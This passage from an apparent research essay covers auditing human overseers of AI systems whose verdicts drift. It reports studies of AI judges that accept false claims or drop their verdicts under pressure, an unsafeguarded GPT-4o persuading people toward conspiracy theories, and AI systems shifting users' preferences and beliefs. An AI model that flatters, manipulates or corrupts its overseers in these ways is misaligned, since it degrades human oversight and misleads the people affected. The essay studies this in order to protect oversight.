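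Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Even those who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces caught no more than 27%. The researchers then asked increasingly direct questions and finally explained the trick, but counting every swap that participants then claimed to have noticed raised the overall total to at most 26%. Before revealing the trick, the researchers described such an experiment to the people who hadn't noticed anything, and 84% of them believed they would have spotted a swap.

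Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blond woman. Their explanations of swapped choices were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. An auditor therefore can't pick out the invented explanations by how convincing they sound.

### Arguing for the opposite view

People may not care much which stranger's face they picked, but they hold moral views more firmly. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A lightly glued slip then came off the page and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted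 to. Participants read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

Participants noticed 41% of the reversals immediately. Slightly more than half went uncorrected, even counting those that participants later claimed to have noticed. Most participants (69%) accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three raters who hadn't seen the ratings estimated each person's view from the transcripts. Their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the false rating for accepted reversals and at 0.59 with the real rating for unaltered answers. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar experiment during a Swedish election, in which voters detected no more than 22% of altered answers.

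*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the effect lasts. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 people, participants rated 12 political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of them moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the others also had to explain it. All of them could change the answers shown, and they corrected about half of the false ones. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later.

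| Response to the false answer | Shift toward it minutes later | Shift a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 3–4 points | About 2 points |
| Accepted it without explaining | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Accepted and explained it | About 30 points | About 20 points |

A week later, 41% of accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%.

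The table somewhat exaggerates the effect, because people were more likely to accept a false answer when they had been unsure of the original. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, corrected or not, since the tablet altered a random selection of answers. In that comparison, altered answers still moved 12 to 13 points more than unaltered ones after a few minutes, and about 5 to 7 points more after a week.

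It's less certain that explaining a false answer increases the shift. Across all altered answers, explaining made no significant difference in either experiment. It made a significant difference only among the altered answers that participants accepted. But participants who had to explain also corrected somewhat more of the false answers, so the ones they still accepted may have been on issues where their views were weaker.

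The effect of false feedback doesn't always last either. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) also found that preferences shifted right after a swap, but Strandberg and colleagues note that the shift was gone a week later.

### Fifty annotators and 200 swapped preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of work overseers do. Fifty crowdworkers each read 20 pairs of AI answers and chose the better answer in each pair. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with one answer, under a heading that labeled it their selection, and were asked to justify choosing it. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. The page didn't show the other answer or whether the displayed one had been on the left or the right.

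The annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of undetected swaps. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each annotator's four swaps as independent, and 11 annotators made all the objections.

One pair of answers was about why Lucifer is called the morning star. An annotator chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The annotator praised this second answer as "specific and accurate". Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

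| Justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fitted the displayed answer | 42 (21%) | Praised a list of steps that only this answer had |
| Fitted the original choice | 69 (34.5%) | Praised details about Columbus that only the chosen answer had |
| Too vague to tell | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

Language models did most of the sorting, with a manual check, so the boundaries between the groups are approximate. When annotators raised no objection, their justifications were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write.

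The study doesn't show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since the swap came after the choice and ordinary labeling software doesn't swap anything. To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu separately trained reward models on data with some preferences reversed. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for better and worse answers shrank faster, and halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. (For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%.) Reversing preferences between closely matched answers did far more damage than reversing the clearest ones. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss many bad verdicts, especially on borderline cases.

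### Explanations that fitted the original choice

Of the 111 justifications left after excluding objections and vague replies, 69 (62%) fitted the answer the annotator had actually chosen. Johansson and colleagues found such cases too. For example, a participant might say they had chosen a woman because she smiled, while holding a photograph of the other woman, who looked solemn.

These annotators may have remembered why they made the choice without noticing that the reason didn't fit the displayed answer. Wu attributes the 69 justifications to this kind of implicit memory. Some annotators may instead have barely read the displayed answer, or have noticed the swap and, without mentioning it, described their real choice. In each case, the explanation still contains information about the original choice, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss explanations altogether.

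However, the researchers could identify these explanations only because the two options differed. In an audit, the overseer judges the same text in January and July. If the overseer says in July that the answer "explains the dose clearly," that remark fits the text equally well whether or not the dose affected either verdict.

### Tests on AI judges

Wu also tested fifteen language models, all now fairly old. Each model chose between two answers in 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

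The models had an advantage over people because their first reply, including the reasons, was still in the conversation. Wu repeated the test with a first reply that contained only the choice. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four models (the largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%). Six models still corrected almost every false claim. In the abstract, Wu attributes detection to "shallow text matching", which describes the four models better than the six.

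Pressure had a much larger effect. When a message described the model's choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better, the typical model retracted its choice 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for the other two. An auditor who questions an AI overseer about a changed verdict should therefore use neutral wording and shouldn't treat a retraction as evidence that the verdict was wrong.

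### Noticing a swap and staying silent

People may notice more swaps than they admit. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 41 and 23 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened when the screen showed the wrong picture, whether or not the person reported it. Participants also failed to report swaps they had detected. Grassi and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence of silent detection.

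The pupil data are good evidence that silent detection happens, but they don't show that people consciously notice every swap. A pupil could respond to a mismatch without the person being aware of it. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil data for swaps that they never reported, even afterward. Similarly, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found that people in Argentina were less confident about altered answers even when they didn't detect the change. Unlike the Swedish voters, they didn't change their voting intentions.

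In Wu's study, nine annotators who hadn't objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Together with the 11 who objected, they bring the share who showed some awareness to 40%. But silent detection wouldn't make explanations more trustworthy, because someone who notices the swap and still defends the answer they didn't choose has given a false account of their choice.

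Politeness might explain the silence, since people may not want to embarrass an experimenter or may assume that they pressed the wrong key. Hall and colleagues tried to make objecting easy by telling participants that there was no time limit and that nobody would judge their opinions. Those who noticed a reversal could say they had misread the statement, and many did. Wu's annotators worked online without an experimenter in the room, although they may have worried about their pay. Politeness also doesn't easily explain why political ratings were still shifted a week later, unless participants were trying to appear consistent.

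The objection that people had no firm preference in the first place has more support. In the political experiments, participants' confidence in their original answers averaged 56 to 58 out of 100 when they accepted the reversal and 70 to 77 when they corrected it. Wu's annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, so many pairs may have been close to ties. Grassi and colleagues found that the effect depended strongly on how different the options were.

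Still, weak preferences can't explain the whole effect. Participants in the moral survey missed 31.4% of reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* also reports that making the choice more personal didn't change the effect. The role of weak preferences is a problem for audits because most flips occur on borderline cases, so explanations are probably least reliable on the cases an auditor most wants explained.

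### Asking for reasons in the right order

In an audit, both verdicts really are the overseer's own, so the explanation may well be true. The auditor's difficulty is that a false one would look the same. The annotators who said they had learned to see irony as manipulation, for example, may have described the change correctly, but their interviews alone can't confirm it. An interview gives better evidence if the custodian follows a fixed order:

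1. At the first verdict, the overseer writes down what decided it and marks the relevant passage in the answer.
2. At the second verdict, the overseer does the same, before anyone mentions the first.
3. The custodian asks follow-up questions about some flipped cases and some unflipped ones, in the same words, without saying which are which.
4. Only then does the custodian show the overseer the first verdict, together with the reason written at the time, and ask about any difference.
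5. The custodian files the reply separately from the earlier reasons.

A reason written in January may also be a rationalization, but the July verdict and the six months with an AI assistant can't have influenced it. Marking a passage helps because many free-form explanations, including more than a third of those in Wu's study, are too vague to check.

In step 3, "What decided your verdict on this answer?" is a better question than "Why did you change your mind?", which assumes a change of mind when many flips are noise. The crowdworkers who changed a quarter of their labels in two weeks would probably have found reasons for many of those changes if asked.

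### Testing a stated reason on new cases

The auditor can test whether an overseer's stated reason predicts later verdicts. None of the experiments described here tested this in people. Suppose an overseer who has become more lenient says, "I now accept answers that cite a source," but the auditor suspects that confident wording is the real cause. The auditor prepares 40 new answers of similar accuracy, ten of each kind in the table below, and mixes them into the overseer's ordinary work with the AI assistant's advice hidden.

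| Accepted, out of 10 | Confident wording | Hesitant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 9 | 4 |
| Cites no source | 8 | 3 |

In these invented results, confident wording raises acceptance from 7 of 20 to 17 of 20, or 50 percentage points. A cited source raises it from 11 of 20 to 13 of 20, or 10 points. The overseer's explanation left out the important effect of confident wording. The explanation could still be true, because with so few cases the effect of a source could plausibly be anywhere from −20 to +40 points.

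The test also shows only what the overseer's verdicts depend on now. To find out whether the preference for confident wording is new, the auditor needs January verdicts on similar answers.

Asking for the reason before testing it can distort the result. An overseer that has just stated a rule about sources may start applying it to be consistent, and the prediction would then come true even if the rule had played no part in the flips. The auditor can avoid this by checking the reason against verdicts the overseer gave before the interview. For example, if the overseer judged 200 ordinary answers without advice in July, the auditor can compare how often it accepted answers with and without a source, among answers of similar quality and wording.

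### When the earlier verdict on file is wrong

An auditor might also show an overseer a false January verdict by accident. The custodian may have mixed up two people's files, or recorded "left" when the software had swapped the two answers. The overseer might then accept the false verdict, defend it and move toward it, as participants did in the political experiments. Memories of events can shift in the same way. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it, and the researchers secretly altered some of their answers. Most participants who accepted an alteration later changed their recollection to match it.

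Strandberg and colleagues don't regard this as irrational. People partly work out what they think from what they have said before, so an apparently reliable record of an earlier opinion is evidence about their own views. On that account, a correct record could also lead an overseer to return to a January verdict that it had good reason to abandon.

The custodian should check the record against the original log before revealing anything, and identify a preferred answer by its text instead of its position. The overseer should have an easy way to dispute the record. An auditor shouldn't plant false verdicts to test an overseer's honesty, because that could change the standards the audit is meant to measure. If an AI assistant tells an overseer, "You accepted an answer like this in January," the overseer should be able to check the original record.

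## Telling corruption from learning

An overseer's explanation of why its verdict changed isn't conclusive, so the auditor has to infer the cause from other evidence. The changed verdicts often don't reveal the cause, because learning and corruption can produce the same changes. If 30 answers went from reject to accept and all of them cite medical journals in a confident tone, the overseer may have learned that the journals are reliable, or it may only have started to favor a confident tone.

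### Why more flips don't help

Suppose the auditor is sure that the drift is real and that its cause is either learning or corruption. Bayes' rule gives the probability of learning after seeing some evidence *E*:

$$P(\text{learning}\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid \text{learning})\,P(\text{learning})}{P(E\mid \text{learning})\,P(\text{learning})+P(E\mid \text{corruption})\,P(\text{corruption})}$$

The auditor starts by giving learning and corruption a 50% chance each. If the 30 flips had a 60% chance of appearing under either cause, the probability of each is now 0.30/(0.30 + 0.30), which is still 50%. Doubling the audit set and finding 60 such flips would make the auditor more certain that the overseer had changed, but wouldn't help identify the cause.

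Evidence helps tell corruption from learning only if it is more probable under one than the other. Suppose an auditor considers the two equally likely, then finds that the overseer's accuracy has risen on audit cases with checkable answers. If the auditor thinks such a rise has probability 0.7 under learning and 0.2 under corruption, the probability of learning goes from 50% to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.10), or about 78%. If accuracy hadn't risen, the probability of learning would have dropped to about 27%.

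Those two likelihoods are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If the assistant is usually right on checkable cases, even a corrupted overseer that copies the assistant's habits might improve half the time, which would lower the 78% to 58%.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and discuss it with an AI system. In the first of four studies, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, which argued either for or against the theory. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference in size that could easily be chance. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false. So the size of someone's shift toward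 the AI's position would reveal almost nothing about whether they had moved toward the truth.

Very large changes were more informative. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If a person was equally likely to have heard either case, moving that far meant a 70% chance (16/(16 + 7)) that they had heard the case against. The comparison is only a rough model of learning and corruption, because the system also made some false claims when arguing against the theories. The researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the data, and an auditor can't assume that overseers' ratings would follow it.

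An overseer may also have learned something and been corrupted in the same six months, so the auditor should do the calculation separately for each kind of case.

### Identical numbers, opposite judgments

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem using two imaginary people whose preferences an AI system can change. Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a believer and wants more of them. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but if it does, she becomes energized and wants more nudges. The reward values are the same in both examples.

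| How the person rates the AI's action | AI does nothing | AI influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the influence | 10 | −100 |
| After the influence | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the person's ratings at each moment. Over three steps, it gets 30 by doing nothing and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by exerting influence, so it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and gets Diana off the couch. Many people would object to Bob's change and welcome Diana's, but a formula that uses only these numbers has to treat the two alike.

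Carroll and colleagues consider the reply that a fuller description would separate the cases, for example by noting that the theories are false. They accept that the argument depends partly on missing information, but doubt that anyone could collect all of it in practice. An auditor with only a table of flips is in the same position and needs facts from outside the table.

### Four accounts of legitimate change

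Which facts matter depends on what makes a change legitimate. Ammann (2023) argued in *Premise one* that people's values are malleable and, in the next post in the series, that only some changes to them are legitimate. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* concludes from this that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. An audit can likewise fail by missing corruption or by undoing what an overseer has learned.

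On one account, a change is legitimate if better information caused it. An overseer who reverses a verdict after reading a careful drug trial meets this test. The test is harder to apply to another study by Costello and colleagues, in which they told the ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell to 6%, from 23% without that instruction, but the arguments still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points. The remaining false claims may explain part of the rise, but a selection of true facts can also lead someone to a false conclusion. An auditor who checks whether the assistant's comments were true should therefore also check what they left out.

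Under a second account, which concerns the process, the change is legitimate if the person could question the influence, consult other sources and stop at any time. Suppose an overseer chooses to discuss difficult cases with a charming assistant every evening and asks it for its best arguments. The overseer could stop at any time, but the assistant may have found exactly the arguments that this person can't resist. Conversely, an overseer can't walk out of a safety course that their employer requires, but may learn a great deal from it.

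Asking whether the person endorses the change on reflection is an unreliable test, because the change can produce the endorsement. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he approves of having seen them. *Who's in Charge?* studied real conversations with the AI system Claude and found that users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to exchanges that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me".

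Waiting longer doesn't always settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. He endorses the change beforehand and rejects it afterward, whereas Bob does the reverse. Some philosophers appeal to an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. But nobody can put an overseer into that state, and Roderick Firth, who proposed such a theory in 1952, thought the observer would have to be omniscient.

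The last account, authorization, works well for flips that follow a change in the rules, but it misses much of what people learn. An overseer who finds a serious error in a medical study has learned something without anyone's permission. An employer can also authorize an assistant without knowing how it will affect the people who use it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways for an AI system to take changing preferences into account, and find flaws in all of them. Several correspond to choices an auditor might make. An auditor who treats the January overseer as the authority locks in old mistakes, while one who treats the July overseer as the authority approves any influence that succeeded. Comparing the overseer with people who never used the assistant shows how the overseer might have developed without it, but that path may have been worse. They also propose allowing only policies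 that every version of the person prefers to having no AI influence. In the examples of Bob and Diana, the only policy this rule allows is for the system to do nothing.

An auditor can combine the information and process accounts by counting drift as "learning" when it comes from better information, skill or reasoning. The auditor should write down what will count as a good reason for drift before seeing the July verdicts. Otherwise it's easy to pick whichever account makes the result look acceptable.

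### Seven patterns and their exceptions

**Accuracy on checkable cases** is the most useful pattern, but it may not extend to cases that can't be checked. Suppose an assistant is excellent on drug doses and poor on safety arguments, and an overseer comes to trust it on both. The overseer's accuracy on doses rises from 80% to 90%, while its verdicts on safety arguments, which nobody can score, get worse. Checkable cases that the assistant is known to get wrong help reveal this, because an overseer that has only absorbed the assistant's habits will do worse on them.

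**Movement toward what the AI favors** may be a sign of corruption or of learning, since students also move toward the views of a good teacher. In Costello and colleagues' study, people moved toward the AI's position whether it argued for the theory or against it. Corruption can also move an overseer away from what the AI favors, as when an overseer irritated by an assistant's constant warnings starts dismissing sound ones.

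A **dose** pattern means that people who use the assistant more change more. This is some evidence that the assistant is involved, although people who already agree with it may choose to use it more. But people who learn something true from an AI also change more with exposure and move toward the AI's view, so even these two patterns together don't indicate corruption. Harm can also occur without a dose pattern, since a bad habit might form completely in the first week and leave no difference between light and heavy users afterward.

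**Fading after the exposure ends** doesn't reliably distinguish corruption from learning either, because skills also fade without practice. An overseer who learned to read electrocardiograms with an assistant's help may lose that skill after a year of other work. The experiments described earlier also found that both accurate corrections and misleading influence can have lasting effects.

**Transfer to new cases** does not by itself show that the overseer has understood a principle. A preference for confident wording applies to every new answer, while a real lesson about one drug may apply to nothing else. Costello and colleagues found that the effects of both kinds of conversation extended to conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. Transfer is more informative when the auditor chooses cases where the supposed lesson and the suspected bias call for different verdicts, such as a confident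 answer that cites a retracted trial.

Effort can fall because someone has become careless or because they have become skilled. A chess master finds a good move faster than a beginner. Effort can also rise for bad reasons, such as when someone spends whole nights collecting support for a conspiracy theory.

**Response to counterarguments** doesn't reliably distinguish learning from corruption. In Costello and colleagues' first study, participants who had heard arguments for a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation, in which an AI system told them it had misled them and corrected its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. So people whose beliefs had just moved in the wrong direction responded very well to counterarguments. Someone who has learned something true may respond worse, for example because they have forgotten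 the evidence and remember only the conclusion. Asking people how convincing they found the original arguments wouldn't have helped either, because they rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them.

Several patterns together can still be stronger evidence than one. If higher accuracy is 3.5 times as likely under learning as under corruption, and successful transfer is twice as likely, the two together raise the odds of learning from 1:1 to 7:1, a probability of about 88%. But the auditor can multiply these ratios only if the two patterns are independent of each other, both under learning and under corruption. An overseer that has copied a good rule from the assistant will show both patterns for the same reason, so the second adds little evidence.

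### Four hundred code reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied people who do much the same work as overseers. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, human reviewers approve software changes proposed by AI agents, request revisions or leave comments. The study covered 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals. Approval of AI-written code rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The difference was larger between the first and last tenth.

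| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Revisions requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The rise didn't come from everyone. About 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving. The rest didn't change.

Approval of AI-written code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. General leniency is unlikely to explain the rise, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. However, these figures compare two large pools of reviews, and only 26 reviewers had enough data for a comparison within individuals. If programmers had begun to give their easier tasks to AI agents, the human-written proposals would have become harder on average, and the two approval rates would have moved apart even if no reviewer had changed.

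Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that AI-written code usually works, and reasonably trusted it more. They may have approved proposals to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have started approving out of habit, without looking closely.

The backlog explanation has some support, because the median time from a proposal's opening to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But most of that time may have passed before anyone looked at the code, and approval was almost uncorrelated with waiting time.

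The researchers favor habituation, probably combined with a growing workload. Their main evidence is that reviewers who became more approving also tended to write fewer comments (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that people who had only adjusted their trust would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before. This argument is weak because the number of comments doesn't measure how carefully reviewers read. If people mostly comment on problems, careful reviewers would also write fewer comments and approve more as the code improved.

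The code may well have improved. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure quality directly, which Yu and colleagues call a crucial limitation. The typical size of a proposal stayed the same, but the quality of a 50-line change can improve while its length stays the same.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. In separate models for 343 reviewers, approval rose with experience for 65% and with the date for 46%. But each person's experience grows as the months pass, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to tell apart.

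Having a reviewer judge the same code changes twice would remove the main uncertainty, because old code doesn't get better. Suppose a reviewer judges 40 old AI-written changes in January and again in July, each in a copy of the software as it was when the change was proposed. Tests and later bug reports have shown that 20 are sound and 20 have serious defects. Here are two invented reviewers with the same January results.

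| Proposals approved | January, both reviewers | July, reviewer A | July, reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, out of 20 | 10 | 17 | 12 |
| Defective, out of 20 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| All 40 | 16 | 20 | 20 |

Both reviewers' approval rates rise from 40% to 50%. Reviewer A has become better at telling good code from bad, while reviewer B has become more lenient toward both. A real audit would need many more proposals to rule out chance.

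Even reviewer B's change might have started with a reasonable inference. If 98% of recent AI-written code works, checking each proposal less closely can be a sensible use of time. But old proposals come from weaker agents, so a reviewer who applies the new level of trust to them will miss more defects. The auditor should therefore add recent code with known defects to the test set. The set should also include human-written proposals, to show whether the change is specific to AI code.

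### Separating the immediate effect from the effects of exposure

Yu and colleagues couldn't control who reviewed AI-written code or how much of it they saw. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe how a trial could control both. Of the 274 reports they reviewed of randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 dealt with changes in people's behavior over repeated use.

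Let *Y*ₜ(*a*, *b*) be the average quality of people's decisions at time *t*, such as the share that are correct. Here *a* is 1 if they had assistance on every earlier case and 0 if they never had it, and *b* is 1 if they have assistance on the current case and 0 if they don't. In this simplified notation, Wang and Baiocchi define four effects:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{global: } \tau_t &= Y_t(1,1)-Y_t(0,0)\\
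\text{immediate: } \delta_t &= Y_t(0,1)-Y_t(0,0)\\
\text{habituation: } \Delta_t &= Y_t(1,1)-Y_t(0,1)\\
\text{skilling: } \lambda_t &= Y_t(1,0)-Y_t(0,0)
\end{aligned}$$

The immediate effect is what assistance does for someone using it for the first time. The habituation effect is how much earlier use changes decisions made with assistance, and the skilling effect is how much it changes decisions made without it. The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose a trial gave these invented results after six months:

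| Correct verdicts | No assistance now | Assistance now |
|---|---|---|
| Never had assistance before | 70% | 80% |
| Had it on every earlier case | 65% | 76% |

The immediate effect is +10 percentage points, but the habituation effect is −4, so the global effect is +6. The assistant still helps, though less than it would help a newcomer. The skilling effect is −5, which Wang and Baiocchi would interpret as a sign of deskilling.

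An overseer audit that hides the assistant's advice measures something close to the skilling effect. But the audit compares people's judgments with their own earlier ones, while the skilling effect is the difference between their judgments and those they would have made on the same date if they had never used the assistant. New guidelines and news events reach both groups in the trial, so they don't distort the comparison between the groups.

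### A trial with staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns people to have assistance throughout, to never have it, or to start or stop having it at different times. A trial with four periods has eight groups.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
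| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Starts in 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stops in 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stops in 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stops in 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

In period 3, the baseline is the average result of people who have never had assistance, meaning the "never" group and the group that starts in period 4. The immediate effect is the average result of the group starting in period 3 minus this baseline, and the skilling effect is the average result of the group stopping in period 3 minus the same baseline. The habituation effect comes from comparing people who have had assistance in all three periods with those who have just started.

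Wang and Baiocchi also derive group sizes that minimize the worst-case estimation error. For 60 people and two periods, their formulas give about 19 who never have assistance, 15 who always have it, 15 who have it only in the second period and 11 who have it only in the first. The six overseers in the earlier example are too few to put even one person in each of the eight groups above.

Switching the assistance on and off at random for each case needs fewer people, but the cases without assistance then come from people who have used it on other cases, and that earlier use can affect their judgments. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, repeated use makes people increasingly likely to agree with the algorithm. If half the cases have assistance, the algorithm is right 80% of the time, and full exposure adds 20 percentage points to the chance of agreement, a long trial of this kind underestimates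 the global effect by 6 points. Hiding an assistant's comments on random answers is still useful for measuring its immediate influence on people who already use it.

The staggered trial assumes that one person's assistance doesn't affect another person's decisions. Calibration meetings could easily break this assumption, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites or clusters when people influence one another. They also assume that the algorithm gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout. A chatbot that writes free text and adapts to its user doesn't meet these conditions, though an employer could come closer by freezing the assistant's version and limiting it to accept-or-reject advice.

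### A known cause with an unknown value

Randomization can show that exposure to an assistant caused a shift. Suppose an employer runs this trial but measures how often overseers accept answers, because many of the answers can't be checked. In month six, with all advice hidden, overseers who had used the assistant accept 58% of the answers, compared with 50% for those who hadn't. With enough overseers, the employer can conclude that exposure raised acceptance by about 8 percentage points.

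That result is equally compatible with an assistant that taught overseers to recognize sound but unusual answers and one that taught them to mistake fluency for accuracy. In Wang and Baiocchi's trials, a positive effect is good because the outcome already measures whether decisions are good. If the outcome is only the acceptance rate, the sign shows the direction of the shift but not whether it was an improvement. Wang and Baiocchi also point out that the signs don't show why people changed, and recommend follow-up interviews, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

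An employer can learn more by randomly assigning people to two groups, one that uses the normal assistant and one that reads the same facts as plain notes, without verdicts or polished prose. If acceptance rises by 8 points in the first group and 7 in the second, the facts probably caused most of the shift. If it rises by only 1 point in the second group, something about the assistant's verdicts or style probably caused most of it.

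The facts might still be one-sided, as they could be when GPT-4o was told to be accurate while arguing for conspiracy theories. A third group could receive the same notes plus relevant facts that the assistant left out. If the rise disappears in that group, the assistant's selection of facts caused it. Someone who hasn't worked with the assistant should decide which missing facts are relevant.

### Questions without an answer key

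Suppose a user with a terminal illness asks an AI system how long people with the same condition usually live. Of two accurate answers, one gives the figures at once and the other first asks whether the user wants to hear them. In January, overseers prefer the gentler answer in 60% of such cases, and in July they prefer the direct one in 60%.

Facts can explain part of such a change. The overseers may have read a survey in which most patients said they preferred a direct answer, and anyone can check whether the survey was sound. But two people can agree on every fact about patients and still disagree because one gives more weight to candor and the other to comfort, and no later event will show that either was right.

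Public opinion doesn't reliably show which judgments are correct either. If an overseer's job is to predict what users will find acceptable, following a change in public opinion is learning. If the job is to judge how an AI system should treat a dying person, the public may be mistaken, so a change in its view is a reason to look at the arguments behind it. Public opinion also stops being an independent check if most people talk to the same AI systems as the overseers do.

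The auditor could ask people who have never used the assistant to judge the same cases. If they prefer the gentler answer, as the overseers did in January, that suggests the overseers have moved away from the views of people the assistant hasn't influenced. It doesn't show the move was a mistake, because the overseers have read hundreds of these conversations and may have noticed something outsiders haven't.

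Someone outside both groups can then write the strongest case for each answer, and everyone reads both cases and judges again in private. If the outsiders come around to the direct answer and the overseers don't change theirs, at least one argument for the July verdicts persuades people who haven't had months of exposure, which is some evidence of learning. But a wrong and extremely persuasive moral argument, the kind Wei Dai feared, would persuade the outsiders too.
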